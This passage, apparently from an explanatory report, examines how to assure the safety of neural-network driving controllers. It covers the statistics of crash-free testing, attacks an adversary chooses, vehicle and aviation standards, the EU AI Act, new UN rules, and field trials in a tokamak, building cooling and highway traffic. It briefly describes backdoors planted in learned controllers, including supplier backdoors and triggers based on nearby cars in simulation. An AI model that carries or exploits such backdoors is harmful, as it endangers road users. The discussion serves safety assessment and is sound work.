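| The car turns only in conditions its designers planned for | Maps, weather limits, a monitor for unfamiliar situations | The monitor misses a lorry reversing through the junction |
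| Distance errors stay below 10 metres | Sensor tests, cross-checks between camera and radar | The detector misses a vehicle altogether |
| The car avoids collisions while errors stay below 10 metres | A closed-loop proof, or tests against newly trained attackers | The proof assumes better brakes than the car has |
| The installed network is the one engineers tested | Control over training data, software and weights | A supplier plants a backdoor |
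| Engineers learn of problems on the road quickly | Event recorders, reports of near misses | The first sign is the same crash in many cars |

Most research on robust training and proofs concerns the third claim. A proof that covers errors up to 10 metres is of little use without evidence for the second claim, which has to come from people who know the sensors.

### What a clean test record can show

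Suppose a car crashes with an unknown probability $p$ in each test episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ episodes without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this *rule of three* in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon.

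After 500 episodes without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.6 percent per turn. At that rate, a car making ten such turns a day would crash about every 17 days. Lowering the bound to one crash in a million turns would require three million crash-free episodes.

The episodes also have to be independent. If a simulator runs 50 traffic scenes ten times each, and the car behaves identically in every run of a scene, the 500 episodes contain only 50 separate tests, so the bound is 6 percent.

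Because traffic deaths are rare, comparing death rates takes far more driving than comparing rates of more common accidents. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

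From calculations like these, Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate self-driving cars' safety, as measured by deaths and injuries, before they go on sale. Some of the comparisons they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but it drove most of them while carrying passengers. A retrained network is also a new controller, so its makers cannot simply add the old network's miles to its record.

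Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared this approach with the rule of three. They found that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting results. After 500 clean episodes, for example, one common neutral assumption gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure rate, and another gives 0.38 percent. If earlier evidence were worth another 1,000 clean episodes, the first bound would fall to 0.2 percent.

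Relying on earlier evidence for a neural controller is hard to justify, because a previous version's good record may not carry over to a retrained one.

Near misses offer another way to learn from fewer miles, because they are much more common than crashes. A European Commission presentation, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reports a test of warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the gap to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time (a score of 0.883). Near misses could reveal a gradual problem, such as a controller that follows too closely, but a backdoor may cause none before its trigger appears.

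### Conditions an attacker picks

The rule of three limits an average. Let $D(x)$ be how often condition $x$ occurs in testing, and $f(x)$ the chance of a crash in that condition. Clean tests provide a bound on the first of these quantities, while an attacker who can choose the condition is interested in the second:

$$\sum_x D(x) f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x f(x)$$

If a condition never occurs in testing, $D(x)$ is zero and $f(x)$ could be 1 without affecting the average. More episodes from the same simulator would tighten the bound on the average but still provide no limit on the maximum.

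At the left turn, the ordinary PPO controller's collision rate rose from zero in normal traffic to 82 percent under the weakest attack, and even CARRL's rose from zero to 38.7 percent under the strongest.

Crash-free episodes under attack are better evidence, but the same limit applies. If the car survives 500 episodes against one attacker, its crash rate against that attacker is probably below 0.6 percent. That bound does not cover an attacker with a different strategy. The rule of three cannot give an overall crash rate across both attackers, because nobody knows how often each kind will appear.

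### What the standards for vehicles and aircraft cover

Several voluntary standards can help engineers build a safety case for a car. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers following the standard search for hazardous scenarios, including previously unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

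ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Some attacks do not fit this division well. A striped fence that confuses a stereo camera exposes a design weakness under ISO 21448, but a person who projects the same stripes onto a vehicle is an attacker, even though they have not broken into any computer. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams could easily fail to assign this case to either team.

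ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification" (a preliminary kind of ISO document), extends the vehicle standards to machine learning. It covers the choice of training data, the properties a network needs to be safe, and the argument that the network has them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no driving test with a pass mark. A learned controller could therefore satisfy UL 4600 if its makers could find convincing evidence.

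The second version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, leaves reinforcement learning for later work. It covers systems that assist or work alongside a human, and networks trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. The ACAS Xu networks, which learned to copy a table, are closer to the systems it covers than a controller that learned by trial and error.

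The aviation guidance is more specific about explanations, separating those that pilots need during a flight from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or after it. A saliency map that helps neither group would have little value.

### The EU AI Act and its delays

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

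The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and be as resilient "as possible" to errors, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, two assessors could look at CARRL's collision rates and disagree about whether it is robust enough. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

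Feedback loops are one example of that gap. Nolte and colleagues use the term for any cycle in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Article 15's provision on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, and it deals with biased outputs. It does not apply to a car whose controller has frozen weights, even though the car has a feedback loop at every control step. The general duty to be resilient to errors would have to cover mistakes that build up through that loop.

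Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It does not specify a method for explaining that output or a test of whether an explanation is correct.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

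The AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to the laws for their own sectors, which the European Union intends to update "in due course" with requirements that match Articles 8 to 15. So as of December 2026, no manufacturer has to show that a learned driving policy meets Article 15 itself. New aviation rules on AI safety components must already take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

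### New UN rules on automated driving

For cars, the more immediate rules are the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, record safety-relevant data, and keep monitoring their cars after sale.

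Two versions share technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU countries, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law.

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations gave countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In the United States, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and the road-safety agency NHTSA is still collecting comments on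 voluntary guidance.

The UN rules rely mainly on the safety case, which must also address cybersecurity. This is sensible because a fixed set of tests can show little, but it requires assessors to know which questions to ask. For example, if a manufacturer presents a low collision rate under attack, the assessor should find out whether anyone trained a new attacker against the finished controller.

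Regulators are still deciding what to do about opaque networks. In a proposal among the October 2026 papers on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan suggests discussing whether cars need separate requirements when a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Its concerns are limited insight into the model's decisions, difficulty in reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident.

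The Netherlands prefers to regulate how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and updates. One advantage, in its view, is that authorities would not need to approve every model update again. That would save a great deal of work, but retraining may not fix all of a network's weaknesses. KataGo's updates, for instance, removed one weakness but left others. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from the UN forum WP.29, recommends that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without further certification. To apply this to a neural controller, somebody would first have to establish whether a change was significant.

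Another October paper, from the United Kingdom, considers approving a driving system separately from the car that uses it. An independent audit could then cover several car models. The paper also warns that a supplier might withhold information, making it harder for a carmaker to rule out a backdoor.

### Learned controllers on real equipment

Some learned controllers have already run real equipment outside commercial driving, and the ways their operators limited the risk are informative.

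The most demanding example is controlling a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnets. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne. It read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once, which had been difficult with conventional control.

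For that part of the experiment, the network directly controlled the coils, and no human could have reacted in time to correct it. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network. During training, the researchers varied the simulated physics and ended episodes in which the plasma reached states that the real machine should avoid. Each experiment lasted a few seconds at most, with nobody near the plasma. A failure could end the experiment or strain the machine, but was very unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers reported no tests with falsified measurements.

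Cooling a building is a slower process, and mistakes do less harm. Google and DeepMind, working with the equipment company Trane, used reinforcement learning to control the cooling systems of two facilities and reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent in 2022. The controller chose settings for the cooling equipment, and the ordinary building controls carried them out.

An earlier Google system used neural networks to choose settings for the company's data centres, and such a slow process allowed many safeguards. Every five minutes, the system predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded any that would break safety limits or whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant could return to its ordinary rules. In 2018, Google reported average savings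 of about 30 percent. Neither account describes a test under attack. An attacker who falsified the temperature readings would affect both the neural networks and the local checks, unless the checks had their own sensors.

In a November 2022 test, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars into ordinary morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when drivers brake more sharply than the car ahead. A small neural network used the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them to adjust the target speed and following distance of the car's factory-fitted cruise control.

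The researchers' early analysis suggested energy savings of 15 to 20 percent in traffic near the controlled cars. The figure is uncertain because they estimated fuel use from recorded movements and could not rerun the same morning without the controlled cars. The network had little authority, since the cruise control enforced its own limits and a trained driver at the wheel could brake.

This network also has only three inputs for an attacker to manipulate. In the simple linear model, an attacker's advantage over random noise would be a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5 for the left-turn car and almost 10 for the tokamak. The cars may still be vulnerable, since a large error in the measured gap alone might be enough for an attack to succeed. The consortium did not report testing attacks on the road. In simulation, researchers at New York University have planted backdoors in traffic-smoothing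 controllers of this general kind, triggered by particular combinations of nearby cars' speeds and positions.

All three projects had safeguards that a driverless car turning left would not have. The tokamak experiment kept people away from the plasma, the cooling system left minutes to correct a mistake, and the cars on the interstate had drivers. The projects' success is good evidence that networks trained in simulation can work on real machines, but much weaker evidence about how a controller would perform with full authority among other road users and only seconds to recover.

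### How much should adversarial results count?

The main reason to discount adversarial results is that most of the attacks need access that few people have, and anyone who has it may have easier ways to crash the car. Proponents of this view also point out that documented attacks on learned controllers in service are rare, while ordinary failures, such as cars misjudging who should give way, happen without any attacker. Demontis and colleagues had already found more than 50 papers on attacks and defences by 2021, but the amount of research is a poor guide to the threat. On this view, a manufacturer with a limited budget should spend most of it on improving ordinary driving.

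This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Few learned controllers have controlled anything worth attacking. A crash caused by a false distance reading could also look like a sensor fault, unless the car had recorded both the reading and an independent measurement.

Attacks on older control systems show that determined attackers falsify measurements and go after safeguards when the target is valuable. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while replaying normal readings to the operators. In 2017, the Triton malware got into the system designed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Neither system used a neural network, and neither attack needed small perturbations. Both attacks required extensive access, which supports the point about access.

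Some interference requires neither technical access nor knowledge of the software. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which exploited the cars' cautious behaviour.

The first argument for giving attacks more weight is that identical copies can fail together. If a part in each of 10,000 cars fails independently on one day in 100,000, the fleet will have about one failure every ten days and rarely two on the same day. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in a neural network that all the cars use could crash many of them on the same day, and the crash rate per mile might be very low until then.

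The second argument is that attacks can find faults that random events will eventually trigger too. The University of Waterloo thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes a "porous boundary between safety and security", because natural and deliberate disturbances can both destabilise a learned policy. Its proposed safeguard must therefore handle both. A control barrier function supervises throttle and brake together, and training penalises the policy whenever the function corrects it.

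How often random sensor errors would match the worst-case attack depends heavily on the fault. In the linear controller with 26 inputs, errors with random signs match it about once in 67 million tries. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten left turns a day with 30 control steps per turn, would make three million tries a day and reach the worst case about every 22 days. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every reading is wrong by the full budget at every step, and most real errors are much smaller. However, real errors are often related. A misaligned sensor, for example, might shift every distance in the same direction for weeks.

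Some adversarial failures have no plausible natural cause, so they matter mainly if someone has a motive to attack. A backdoor with a carefully chosen trigger may never activate by accident, and KataGo's weakness seems to have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary play. Other failures can occur without an attacker, such as when a roadside fence with repeating stripes confuses a stereo camera.

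It makes more sense to judge each attack by what it requires than to accept or dismiss all adversarial results together. An attack that uses a printed pattern or another car's driving belongs in the safety case alongside bad weather and careless drivers. An attack that requires control of the perception software is first a reason to examine who can modify that software. If such an attack causes a crash that a better policy would have avoided, engineers should also check whether a dirty lens, a misaligned radar or a striped fence could produce the same readings.
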